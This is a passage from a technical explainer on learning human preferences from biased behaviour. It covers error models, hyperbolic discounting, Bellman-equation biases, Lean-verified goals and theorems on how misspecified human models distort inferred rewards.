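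Later researchers have used T-REX where a ranking is available. *SLOT-V* (2022), a paper on robots whose movements make their intentions easy to read, adapted T-REX as a baseline and took the ranking from a legibility score. RLHF works in much the same way, except that developers usually collect comparisons of the chatbot's own answers.

Rankings might even help Alice. Suppose that each morning she ranks the previous evenings, and always ranks those at the café highest. A machine that learned from her rankings would take her to the café, even though she went to the doughnut shop seven times in ten. But this treats her morning rankings as a better guide to her preferences than her evening choices. That may be a good error model, but someone has to choose it, just as they do when the machine learns by asking people what they want.

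### Goals that a computer can check

A machine doesn't have to learn its goal from people if there is another way to score its results. In chess, the rules determine who has won, so a program can play against itself, find out which moves lead to wins, and improve without seeing a human game. AlphaZero learned this way, so its designers didn't need to know how people go wrong at chess. As Zhang and colleagues note, it far surpassed earlier champion chess programs.

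Computer code can be scored in a similar way, by running it on test cases. So can mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. A program can then write candidate proofs and get a reliable verdict on each. Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, report that an agent combining a language model with Lean resolved 9 of 353 open problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. The checker guided a search in this case, but its verdicts can also serve as rewards in training.

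A much bigger result came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the Associated Press (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*), he found it with the company's AI model, Claude, and wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. A day later, the communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

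Neither account explains how Anthropic trained Claude, so the proof isn't evidence for any particular training method. But it does show that people can confirm a result they couldn't have produced and don't yet understand, without having to correct for the biases of number theorists.

People still have to supply the goal. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false. No one could prove it, which would expose the mistake, but a mistake that made a statement easier to prove could go unnoticed.

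The post counts around 38 OpenAI theorems, out of 290 that came with Lean code, for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The risk of such a mismatch was small for the Riemann Hypothesis, because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

Most goals are harder to state than a theorem. If three tests are the only specification for a sorting program, it can pass them by memorising the three answers, without being able to sort any other list. Someone could build a checker that judged the choice between cake and salad by measuring blood sugar, but they would already have decided that blood sugar matters more than enjoying lunch. If they were wrong, the machine would pursue the wrong goal.

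### Where an error model is still necessary

Christiano's argument concerns machines that learn their goals from people's behaviour, so it doesn't cover chess programs that learn from the rules or provers that learn from Lean. It does cover voting, low-temperature imitation and learning from rankings, where it holds up fairly well. Each of these methods improves on people by discarding some of what they do, and each relies on an assumption about error to decide what to discard. Christiano was therefore right that such a machine needs an error model, but the model can be as simple as "people make different mistakes" or "people judge better than they perform".

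A short error model fails when most people make the same mistake, repeat it when they judge the results, and have no outside evidence that reveals it. Many jobs meet these conditions only in part. City planners may underestimate how long construction takes, but the completion dates are on record. A machine could learn from finished projects to forecast better than the planners, without a theory of why they are optimistic.

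No record shows whether a new road was worth the houses that the city knocked down to build it. If most planners give too little weight to the people who lived there, a vote among planners and their rankings of past schemes will both repeat the error. To judge this better than the planners do, by their own standards, a machine would need to know the direction and rough size of their bias.

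## Writing known human biases into the model

For some biases, psychologists already know the direction and rough size. The most direct way to use that knowledge is to write the bias into the planner as a formula, then infer preferences by running the planner backwards as usual. If the planner includes temptation, we can explain Alice's choice of doughnuts without concluding that she likes them best.

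Evans and colleagues wrote temptation and false beliefs into their model. They built planners for imaginary people walking around a small grid of streets to find a meal, and a program that inferred from a few walks what each person wanted.

### Temptation as a formula

Their model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value with delay:

value now = reward / (1 + k · delay).

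The number k measures impatience, and at k = 0 delay makes no difference. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so bringing a reward a minute closer raises its value much more if the reward is already near.

Suppose k is 1 per minute, the café is worth 2 to Alice and doughnuts are worth 1. One doughnut shop is 4 minutes from where she starts. The café is 7 minutes away, and the shortest route to it passes a second branch of the doughnut shop after 5 minutes. (The layout follows the paper's map, but the numbers are only illustrative.) At the start, the café has a discounted value of 2/8 = 0.25 and the nearer doughnut shop 1/5 = 0.2, so Alice sets off for the café. When she reaches the door of the second branch, the doughnuts have their full value of 1 and the café, still two minutes away, has a value of 2/3, so she goes in for doughnuts.

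This walk is odd for anyone with consistent preferences. Alice would have gone to the nearer branch if she had wanted doughnuts all along, or kept going if she had wanted the café.

Alice ends up there because she is what economists call *naive*. When she plans her route, she assumes that she will weigh the options at the door the way she weighs them now. Beth has the same preferences and impatience, but she is *sophisticated*, meaning she correctly predicts her lapses. She knows that the shortest route would end in doughnuts after 5 minutes, which is worth only 1/6 to her now. If a detour that avoids the second branch reaches the café in 8 minutes, it is worth 2/9, or about 0.22. Beth takes the detour because this is also more than the nearer doughnut shop is worth to her.

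In the planner, the two women differ only in the delay used to simulate a later choice. The naive woman's delay is still counted from the present, while the sophisticated woman's is reset to zero, as it will be when she makes that choice.

False beliefs require a different change to the model. The planner gets a probability for each relevant fact, such as whether the noodle shop is open, and plans with those probabilities instead of the truth. The model can then predict that someone who is sure a closed shop is open will walk to it.

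### Inferring the preference and the bias together

The program doesn't know in advance whether it is watching an Alice or a Beth. It considers many combinations of what the person wants, what they believe, how impatient they are, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or free of the bias altogether. For each combination, it runs the planner, works out how probable the observed walk would be, and applies Bayes's rule:

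P(combination | walk) ∝ P(walk | combination) × P(combination).

The bias makes a single walk quite informative. If the program knew that Alice was naive, with k = 1 and no random errors, it could infer from her one lapse that she values the café at between 1.6 and 3 times as much as the doughnuts. She would set off for the café only if it was worth more than 1.6 times as much, and stop for doughnuts only if it was worth less than 3 times as much.

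Other combinations can explain the same walk. Alice may be very erratic, or she may not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open. Beth's detour goes past the noodle shop, so if that shop is closed, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café. The program keeps all of these explanations and gives each a probability.

Evans and colleagues then gave the program three walks by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the detour. Under a model that leaves out temptation, this person prefers doughnuts and the café visit is a random error. Their program instead gave a probability of only 59%, but in favor of the café. The person went there less often, but someone who simply liked doughnuts would have little reason to take the detour.

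In a 2017 blog post, Steinhardt and Evans gave a similar example about procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper, and each day she can work on it or relax. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or never, since waiting gains nothing. Alice does it on the last day. After she has relaxed for six days, a program that allows only for random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. A program that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns that a high probability.

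### Checking the model against human observers

Alice and Beth are invented, so they have no true preferences to check the program against. Evans and colleagues instead compared the program with people, reasoning that people have a lot of practice at working out what others want in everyday situations.

A first group of 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and saw two earlier trips to the café. They then rated several explanations of the new walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route, and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. A second group had no such background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or a plain preference, such as liking one doughnut shop more than the other. For both routes, the program's three highest-ranked explanations were the same as people's.

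Finally, 50 people saw the three walks with two doughnut dinners, and 54% of them thought the walker preferred the café, close to the program's 59%. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result is also consistent with an even split, but people weren't just counting visits, which would have favored the doughnuts.

Agreement with observers shows that the program infers preferences from behaviour roughly as people do. But people might all misread Alice in the same way, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work. They also had to decide what counts as her preference. Their program reports the value of each meal before discounting, which makes impatience a mistake by definition. A researcher who thought Alice really valued living for the moment could keep the same formula and report the discounted values instead.

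### Mistaken physics and short-sighted plans

People can also fail because they misunderstand how the world responds to them. A driver who thinks an icy road is dry will brake too late, and a program that assumes the driver knows the road is icy may infer that they wanted to skid. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) treats such a person as acting sensibly in a world with different physics. Its method first uses the person's actions on tasks with known goals to find the physics under which those actions would have made sense. It then uses that physics to interpret the person's behaviour when the goal is unknown.

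In a simulated grid world, this let inverse reinforcement learning recover accurate reward functions from misguided behaviour, where the standard method failed. Inferring the physics and the rewards at the same time, with no known goals, worked much less well.

Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft with awkward thrusters. The players acted as though gravity was weaker than it was, and their actions made most sense in a slower version of the game. A program used this slower version to infer where each player expected the craft to go next, then chose the action that would take it there in the real game. Players crashed significantly less often and landed successfully more often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. This is good evidence that the model captured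 something true about real people, though the experiment tested inferences about their next intended move, not their reward functions. The method also assumes that the player's beliefs don't change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning a task, whose mistakes change as they improve.

Someone with accurate beliefs can still fail to think far enough ahead. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, wrote a planner that looks a limited number of steps ahead, carries out those steps, and then plans again. It can also confuse its goal or make a mistake in carrying out an action. In one of their puzzles, a player wants a red gem behind two locked doors, but spends their only key on the first door instead of collecting two more keys, which puts the gem out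 of reach. Human observers and a program that uses the short-sighted planner both still infer that the player wants the red gem. A Boltzmann model assumes that the player has thought the whole puzzle through, so it gives more probability to a yellow gem that needs no key.

In another task, a builder stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. When the tower reads "paer", people guess that the builder meant "pear". The Boltzmann model rates "reap" as more likely, which takes fewer moves to reach from there. The new model's guesses correlated with people's at 0.87 and 0.86 on the two tasks, higher than the Boltzmann model's. The simpler models did slightly better when the only mistakes were fumbled actions, the kind of error they were designed for.

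### Eight biases in one equation

Each of these planners covers a few kinds of mistake. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, wanted to compare many kinds on equal terms, so they started from the equation that defines perfect planning and changed it one piece at a time. The *Bellman equation* says that the value of a situation is the reward from the best available action plus the value of wherever that action leads:

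V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)].

Here s is the current state, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of each, and γ is a number just below 1 that slightly discounts the future. Changing any part of the equation produces a different kind of biased planner.

| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Better actions become more likely, not certain | Boltzmann rationality |
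| Probabilities | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities | Good outcomes seem too likely, or too unlikely | Optimism or pessimism |
| Rewards | Losses weigh more than gains | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future rewards | Only the best moment counts | Neglect of duration |
| Discount γ | The future counts for much less | Short-sightedness |
| Number of steps considered | Nothing counts beyond a fixed horizon | Short-sightedness |
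| Form of discounting | Value falls steeply at first, then slowly | Hyperbolic discounting |

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function, so there would be nothing to check the machine's answer against. Asking people wouldn't solve this, since their replies may be biased too.

The simulated people acted in three settings. The first was a set of 20 small worlds with random rules, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The second was a five-by-five frozen lake with holes to avoid and two prizes of unknown size, where walkers slipped sideways a fifth of the time. The third was a driving simulator in which a car had to merge into a lane between two slower cars.

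They scored each inference by its *log loss*, which is −log of the final probability the machine gives to the true reward function, so lower is better. In the random worlds, a machine that ignores the behaviour and keeps its starting probabilities, or *prior*, scores log 64 ≈ 4.16, and a useful inference has to score lower than that.

### When inference is worse than ignorance

Chan and colleagues first gave the machine the true planner, then replaced it with a Boltzmann planner, the usual default. The machine did far worse with the default, often so much worse that it would have been better off keeping its prior. This loss was much larger than the differences in performance between one correctly modelled bias and another.

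Alice's record shows that observation can make a machine's estimate of her preferences worse. She actually prefers the café, and a machine that starts with even odds gives this a probability of 1/2, for a log loss of 0.69. After ten evenings, the noise-only program has odds of 55 to 1 for doughnuts, so it gives the café a probability of 1/56, for a log loss of about 4.03.

The same thing happened with short-sighted people on the frozen lake. Someone who looks no more than four steps ahead may head for a nearby prize because the larger one is beyond their horizon. The Boltzmann planner assumes they considered both prizes, so their choice implies that the nearby one can't be much smaller.

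An error model might only need to be roughly right. When the machine's model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it still did better than the Boltzmann default in many cases. It even did better when it had the wrong one of the two kinds of short-sightedness in the table, with a fixed horizon assumed for someone who discounted too heavily, or the reverse. But each simulated person had only one bias, and the model usually had the right type, whereas real people have several biases at once.

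### How a biased person can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that people with some biases often revealed more about their rewards than rational people did, provided that the machine had the right model of the bias. They had expected a perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from.

The simplest case in their paper has two actions. Suppose Alice can go to the café or stay at home. Staying at home is worth 0 to her, the café is worth 1, 2 or 3, and a machine has to infer which. If she is perfectly rational, she goes to the café every evening in all three cases, so the machine can't tell them apart. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she goes on 73% of evenings when the café is worth 1, 88% when it is worth 2, and 95% when it is worth 3. After enough evenings, the machine can work out the value from how often she stays at home.

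A perfectly rational agent behaves the same way under many different rewards, so its behaviour doesn't show which of them it has. A bias can make behaviour depend on the size of a preference as well as its direction. In the driving simulator, drivers differed in how much they cared about keeping up their speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, whereas those who planned only three or five steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed and left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. With four possible reward functions, the machine's log loss under the prior was 1.386. Watching the far-sighted drivers reduced it only to 1.383, but watching those who planned three steps ahead reduced it to 0.690, which means the probability the machine gave the true reward function rose from 25% to about 50%.

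In the random worlds, with 30 observed steps, every bias except loss aversion made inference easier than perfect rationality did for at least one strength of the bias. This comparison favors the biases because it uses the best strength of each, and many other settings made inference harder.

The café example also works only because the machine has the correct value of β, since carelessness and a weak preference can produce the same choices. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a machine needs a precise model of irrationality to take advantage of it. They mention training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that the designers would at least know which bias to model. Without such training, a machine can still learn what irrational people want, but it may fail if it lacks an accurate model of how they are irrational.

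### Deriving a bias from poor memory

The biases in the table are descriptions of behaviour, each with its own formula. Some recent work instead starts from a limitation of the mind and derives the biased behaviour from it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does this for attention, and *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) does it for memory. The simulated people in the second paper act as well as they can on what they remember, but their memories decay.

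The test is a T-shaped maze, a classic task for working memory. A walker starts in the corridor and can step down into a room with an object in it, such as a ball. The exits are at the two ends of the T, and the walker succeeds by going to the one marked with the same object. At every step, the walker has a fixed chance of forgetting each sighting it still remembers. At a forgetting rate of 0.4, it remembers a given sighting after three steps 0.6³ ≈ 22% of the time.

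Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find the best policy for each of eleven forgetting rates, from 0 to 1. With perfect memory, the walker glances at the object and goes straight to the right exit. At a rate of 0.4, the walker lingers in the room to collect more sightings. At 0.7, they set off, forget, and go back to check. At 1, they guess without looking. Nobody programmed in the lingering or double-checking. A program that assumed good memory would not easily account for either behavior, and might infer that the walker liked being in the room.

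To run this planner backwards, a machine has to estimate the forgetting rate, which stays fixed, and what the walker currently remembers, which keeps changing. Zhu and colleagues use a method called *nested particle filtering*. The machine keeps a set of guesses about the forgetting rate, and for each one a set of guesses about the contents of the walker's memory. After every step, it:

1. updates each imagined memory, letting some sightings decay at the guessed rate;
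2. works out what a walker with that memory would believe about the object;
3. calculates how likely such a walker would be to take the step that the real one took;
4. gives more weight to the guesses that made the step likely.

The average error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 steps and ended below 0.01 after 100. In one run, the estimate moved between 0.4 and 0.6, which lead to similar behaviour, before settling on the correct 0.4. The researchers then trained an assistant that could stay silent, remind the walker of the object, or recommend a direction, with a larger penalty for more intrusive help. It mostly stayed silent with people who had good memories and gave reminders to moderately forgetful ones. It recommended directions to the most forgetful, since they would have forgotten a reminder before they could use it.

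These are good results on an easy version of the problem. The same model generated the walkers and interpreted them, and the true forgetting rate was always one of the eleven candidates. Zhu and colleagues note that their method assumes full knowledge of how the maze works, and that their model of memory is probably too simple for real people. The machine was also given the walker's goal. To learn preferences this way, it would have to infer the goal and the forgetting rate together, because someone who keeps returning to the room might be forgetful or might like the ball.

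### What a hand-written model leaves out

A researcher who models a person's biases correctly can still be wrong about the rest of that person's situation. Steinhardt and Evans describe three ways this can happen.

The model has to account for what the person knew. Suppose someone walks to a café and finds that it has closed for the day. If the model assumes that they knew the opening hours, it has to explain the trip some other way, such as by a fondness for walking. The false-belief planner can handle this case, but only if somebody has included opening hours among the things a person might be wrong about. Similarly, a model of someone's typing would have to allow for forgotten passwords, or it might infer a preference for resetting them.

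The model also has to specify which actions were open to the person. Suppose a machine watches a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. The machine will treat the blow as evidence of the pilot's values if it counts it as a choice, but the blow is little evidence of them if the pilot couldn't have done otherwise. Software that labels the actions in a video builds in an assumption about which ones were choices, whether or not its designers thought about it. The machine can't correct the label because it never sees what went on in the pilot's head.

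The third gap concerns long-term plans. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boredom predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but if it gets a few details of the plan wrong, its accuracy falls below 99%. A researcher who chose between the two by accuracy would then pick the model that is completely wrong about what the person wants.

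Steinhardt and Evans add that there are probably other sources of error. Alanqary and colleagues list limitations that their planner omits, and Chan and colleagues note that people have a mixture of biases, some of them undiscovered. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a list of these errors was complete, since good predictions wouldn't prove it, as the example of the 99 boring days illustrates.

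A longer list of biases creates its own problems. If a model included all eight of Chan and colleagues' biases, with ten possible strengths for each, there would be 100 million combinations to consider, even before counting the possible reward functions. A more efficient search would help with the computing. But each added bias also provides another possible explanation for a choice, so the same behaviour reveals less about what the person wants.

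Whether an incomplete list of biases is good enough depends on how much harm an omitted bias can do. It could be enough for ordering lunch, where people can complain the next day if they didn't like the meal. For city planning, researchers would have to guess which biases matter, with little feedback on what they had missed.

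## How accurate the bias model has to be

Nobody can show that a list of biases is complete, so any planner that researchers write down will be somewhat wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a slight error in the planner can reverse someone's apparent preferences, in which case a better planner may be no safer than a worse one. It also proves that a slightly wrong planner can lead to an only slightly wrong reward function, and argues that this is more likely in practice. If so, every advance in psychology makes it safer to act on the machine's conclusions.

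A few adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, describe the reward function. Alice's might have one, the value of the café minus the value of the doughnuts. The machine picks the parameters that make the recorded behaviour most probable under its assumed planner. Its error is the squared distance between those parameters and the true ones.

They measure the error in the planner by *KL divergence*:

KL = Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a)).

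Here p(a) is how often the person takes action a, and q(a) is how often the assumed planner would take it given the person's true reward function. The divergence is zero when the two match, and grows as the person more often takes actions that are unlikely under the planner. If Alice stops for doughnuts on 70% of evenings and the planner would stop on 55%, the divergence is about 0.05.

### How a tiny error can ruin the inference

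The first theorem is the bad news. Take any assumed planner, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the divergence, however small. If actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, there is a possible person who stays within the limit in every situation but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. The theorem puts the squared error at more than half the largest squared distance between any two settings of the parameters. (This is slightly too strong. If the machine infers a number in the middle of its range, the true number is at most half the range away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum.)

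One of their examples amounts to a person turning a dial that runs from 0 to 1. The person wants low settings and behaves almost exactly as the Boltzmann planner predicts, except that they choose settings in a tiny band next to 1 about a billion times as often as it predicts. If the band covers a trillionth of the dial, they still land in it less than once in a thousand tries, so the planner's predictions are nearly perfect. But the only setting the machine observes is 1, which falls inside the band, so it wrongly concludes that the person wants high settings.

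The proof puts a band like this around every recorded action. The bands barely affect the divergence, which averages over everything the person might do, but they greatly change how probable the recorded actions are.

Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, because the proof tailors the person's quirks to the data after the fact. The recorded actions are also unrepresentative, since the person would almost never do anything similar. This seems right, since present bias makes people favour snacks they can eat now, whether or not a researcher records the choice. Still, the theorem shows that a small divergence doesn't by itself guarantee a good inference.

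### When a small error stays small

The second theorem also assumes *strong log-concavity*. Hong and colleagues give the example that if someone already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never switch them to vanilla. More generally, an action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises should not become more likely again as the parameter rises further, so a graph of the logarithm of the action's probability against the parameter can have at most one peak. "Strong" means that the curve also bends downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, c.

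If this holds for both the true planner and the assumed one, then

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the average is over the situations that the person actually gets into. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.05, the squared error is at most 0.2 on average, which corresponds to an error of about 0.45 in the parameter itself. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

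With plenty of data, the machine picks the parameters with which its planner best fits the person's behaviour. The true parameters fit less well, but the gap can't exceed the divergence between the person's behaviour and the planner's when it has the true parameters. Log-concavity means that the fit worsens at a minimum rate as the parameters move away from the best ones, so the true parameters can't be far from those the machine picked.

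The guarantee is weak when behaviour responds only slightly to the reward, because c is then small. Suppose a machine assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and that the difference in reward between her two meals is between −2 and 2. Then c is about 0.105, and a divergence of 0.05 guarantees only that the squared error is at most 0.95.

The actual error can be much smaller than the limit. If the café is better by 1, the Boltzmann planner predicts that Alice goes there on 73% of evenings.

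| Evenings at the café | KL divergence | Inferred value of café minus doughnuts |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 65% | 0.016 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.40 | −0.85 |

If she is only mildly tempted, the machine underestimates how much she prefers the café but still takes her there. It takes her to the wrong place only if she gives in on most evenings.

Log-concavity can fail even for a sensible person. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a walker stands in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and going up is best when a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. Seeing the walker go up therefore doesn't reveal whether the parameter is low or high. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the second theorem when its log-concavity assumption is false could lead to a catastrophically bad inference without anyone knowing it.

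They also derive upper limits on the divergence for two biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs about how the world works. Each limit is a constant times the size of the bias, but the constant can be very large. Suppose a world has five actions and rewards of up to 4, and the planner uses a discount factor of 0.98 while the person uses 0.97. The limit is then about 670, far too high to guarantee a divergence of 0.05 or less.

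### Tests with simulated and real people

Experiments can show whether typical errors are smaller than these limits. Hong and colleagues first simulated walkers on three small grids with lava to avoid. A walker could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a longer, more dangerous route to a goal worth 3. The walkers slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The machine was given everything except the value of the goal.

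Some walkers underestimated how often they would slip, so they headed for the goal even when the waypoint was the better choice. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. As the researchers increased each bias from zero, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence, and small divergences always came with small errors. The divergence also predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did, since the same misjudgement about slipping changed behaviour more on some grids than on others.

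The researchers then had the machine infer where a player was trying to land in Lunar Lander, the game that Reddy and colleagues used. Some simulated players misjudged how much the engines would push them sideways. Others were still learning, which the researchers simulated by stopping the players' training early. Again, larger divergences led to larger errors, with no sudden jumps.

Finally, they recorded ten people playing a simpler version and trained a program to imitate them. People tended not to account for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They treated the imitator as the true human planner. The machine assumed a planner that mixed the imitator with a near-perfect player, and its inferences improved steadily as the imitator's share rose.

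This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The machine had to infer only one number, so it had few ways to go wrong. The mixtures also moved in a straight line towards the imitator, so the best of them was perfect by construction. A psychologist who adds present bias to a model but leaves out projection bias might not get steadily closer to the truth. In the cake and salad example, if the real explanation is misjudged appetite, a model that assumes present bias fits the choices much better than one that assumes noise, but both recommend the wrong lunch.

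### Which wrong planners give the right answer

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) takes a different approach and introduces a framework for determining exactly which mistakes about the planner do no harm. Skalse and Abate extend the framework in their 2024 paper.

Suppose a machine assumes that a person plans in one way, but the person plans in another. Skalse and Abate call the assumed planner *robust* to this difference if, whatever the person wants, every reward function the machine could infer from unlimited data is equivalent to the true one. They also require that the assumed planner can produce any behaviour the person might show, so that the machine never observes behaviour that its model rules out. Finally, the inferred reward function must also be equivalent to the true one when the assumed planner is correct, which rules out cases where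 two errors happen to cancel.

They use two standards for whether two reward functions are equivalent. The looser one requires the functions to have the same best policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a machine can't find or carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

The results cover the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and *maximum causal entropy* planners, the three that researchers use most. In the last of these, people maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. It fits someone who avoids plans that a single mistake would ruin, such as a traveller who takes a slow direct train over a faster route with several connections.

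| Assumed planner | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

The Boltzmann planner does fairly well by the looser standard. People's mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as the best action is still the one they take most often in every situation. A majority vote gives the right answer under much the same condition. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because outside the doughnut shop her most common action is to go in. The theorem also shows that the condition is necessary, so the Boltzmann planner isn't robust to any planner that makes the wrong action the most common one.

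By the stricter standard, even differences that look harmless matter. Suppose Alice picks her favourite, the café, most often, but picks her third choice more often than her second. A machine that models her with the Boltzmann planner will identify her favourite but rank the other two in the wrong order.

### Getting β wrong

If the café is better by 1 and Alice's true β is 1, a machine that assumes a β of 2 infers a gap of 0.5, and one that assumes 0.5 infers a gap of 2. Both machines still rank the café first. Skalse and Abate find that a wrong β doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it multiplies every reward by the same number.

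That result depends on the person having the same β for every choice. Suppose someone chooses carefully between two flats, with a β of 3, and carelessly between two jobs, with a β of 1. The better flat is worth 1 unit more to them than the other flat, and the better job is worth 2 units more than the other job. They pick the better flat 95% of the time and the better job 88% of the time. A machine that assumes a β of 1 for both choices infers differences of 3 and 2 units, and wrongly concludes that they care more about the choice of flat. The usual method of training chatbots also assumes a β of 1 for every choice raters make.

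The size of the reward also matters if the machine has to weigh it against something else. If it estimates that the café is better by 2 when the true gap is 1, it will pay a booking fee that costs Alice 1.5.

With limited data, overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose that Alice is very careless, with a true β of 0.2, so she picks the better café only 55% of the time. In about a quarter of ten-evening records, she will go there four times or fewer. Suppose she goes four times, and the machine is again deciding whether the café or the doughnut shop is better by 1. With the correct β, the odds are about 1.5 to 1 in favour of doughnuts, which is wrong but suitably uncertain. If the machine assumes a β of 3, the odds are about 400 to 1. If it instead underestimates a careful person's β, it still reaches the right answer but takes longer to become confident.

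### Misjudging the options

A machine can also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. Suppose Alice chooses exactly as the Boltzmann planner predicts, but the café is closed on half of her evenings and the machine treats it as always open. She goes there on about 37% of evenings, so the machine infers that doughnuts are better by 0.55. Even a perfect model of her psychology wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from counting evenings when the café was closed as evenings when she chose not to go.

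Leaving an option out of the model can do less harm. In the Boltzmann formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. If Alice sometimes eats at a noodle shop that isn't in the model, and the machine ignores those evenings, it still correctly infers the difference in how much she values the café and the doughnuts, though it will never suggest the noodle shop.

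Skalse and Abate cite *Choice set misspecification in reward inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) as showing that wrong assumptions about which options a person had are sometimes catastrophic.

### Small errors about patience and the world

The most pessimistic results concern the discount factor and the rules of the environment. Skalse and Abate prove that for all three standard planners, even the slightest error in either one removes any guarantee that the inferred reward function is close to the true one.

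The distance between two reward functions ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they are opposites. A small distance guarantees that acting on one instead of the other causes little regret, relative to the difference between the best and worst policies. If the discount factor or the rules are wrong, the planners can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is already very large.

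Suppose someone can stay at home or leave for good, and each step into the future multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. Add a fine of 100 to their reward function for every step at home and a fine of 1,000 for leaving. The fines for staying forever add up to 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000, the same as the fine for leaving at once. The person therefore behaves as they did before, and an observer can't tell whether the fines are part of their reward function.

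With a discount factor of 0.99, the same fines make staying cost 10,000, while leaving still costs 1,000. A machine that uses 0.99 when it acts on the reward function could then push the person out of the house, whatever they wanted. If the factor is 0.901 instead, the costs differ by only about 10, but fines a thousand times larger would make them differ by about 10,000. Because the added rewards can be of any size, no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe. (Changes of this kind are known as *potential shaping*.)

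An error about the environment causes a similar problem. Suppose people slip on an icy bridge one time in ten. Someone who values every crossing at 1 behaves exactly like someone who values a safe crossing at 0 and a slip at 10, since both expect 1 on average. If people actually slip one time in five, each crossing is worth 2 to the second person but still 1 to the first. A machine can't tell these people apart by watching them cross where the slip rate is one in ten, and might send either of them to icier bridges.

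Skalse and Abate also consider small arbitrary changes in behaviour. A person who prefers the café by 0.01 goes to the café 50.25% of the time, and a person who prefers the doughnuts by 0.01 goes to the café 49.75% of the time. These two people have opposite preferences but behave almost identically, so a change of half a percentage point in behaviour can make the machine infer the wrong preference. The same is true of any planner whose behaviour changes smoothly with the reward.

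This seems harmless if the person is nearly indifferent, because the wrong meal leaves them only 0.01 worse off. But a very careless person with a strong preference would produce the same percentages, and a mistake would leave that person much worse off. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof uses reward functions very close to zero, which may be rare. They then show that requiring reward functions to have some minimum size doesn't help, because potential shaping can make a reward function large without strengthening the preferences it represents.

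### Why both sets of results can be true

Hong and colleagues find that small errors in the discount factor have small effects, while Skalse and Abate prove that such errors can have huge effects. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

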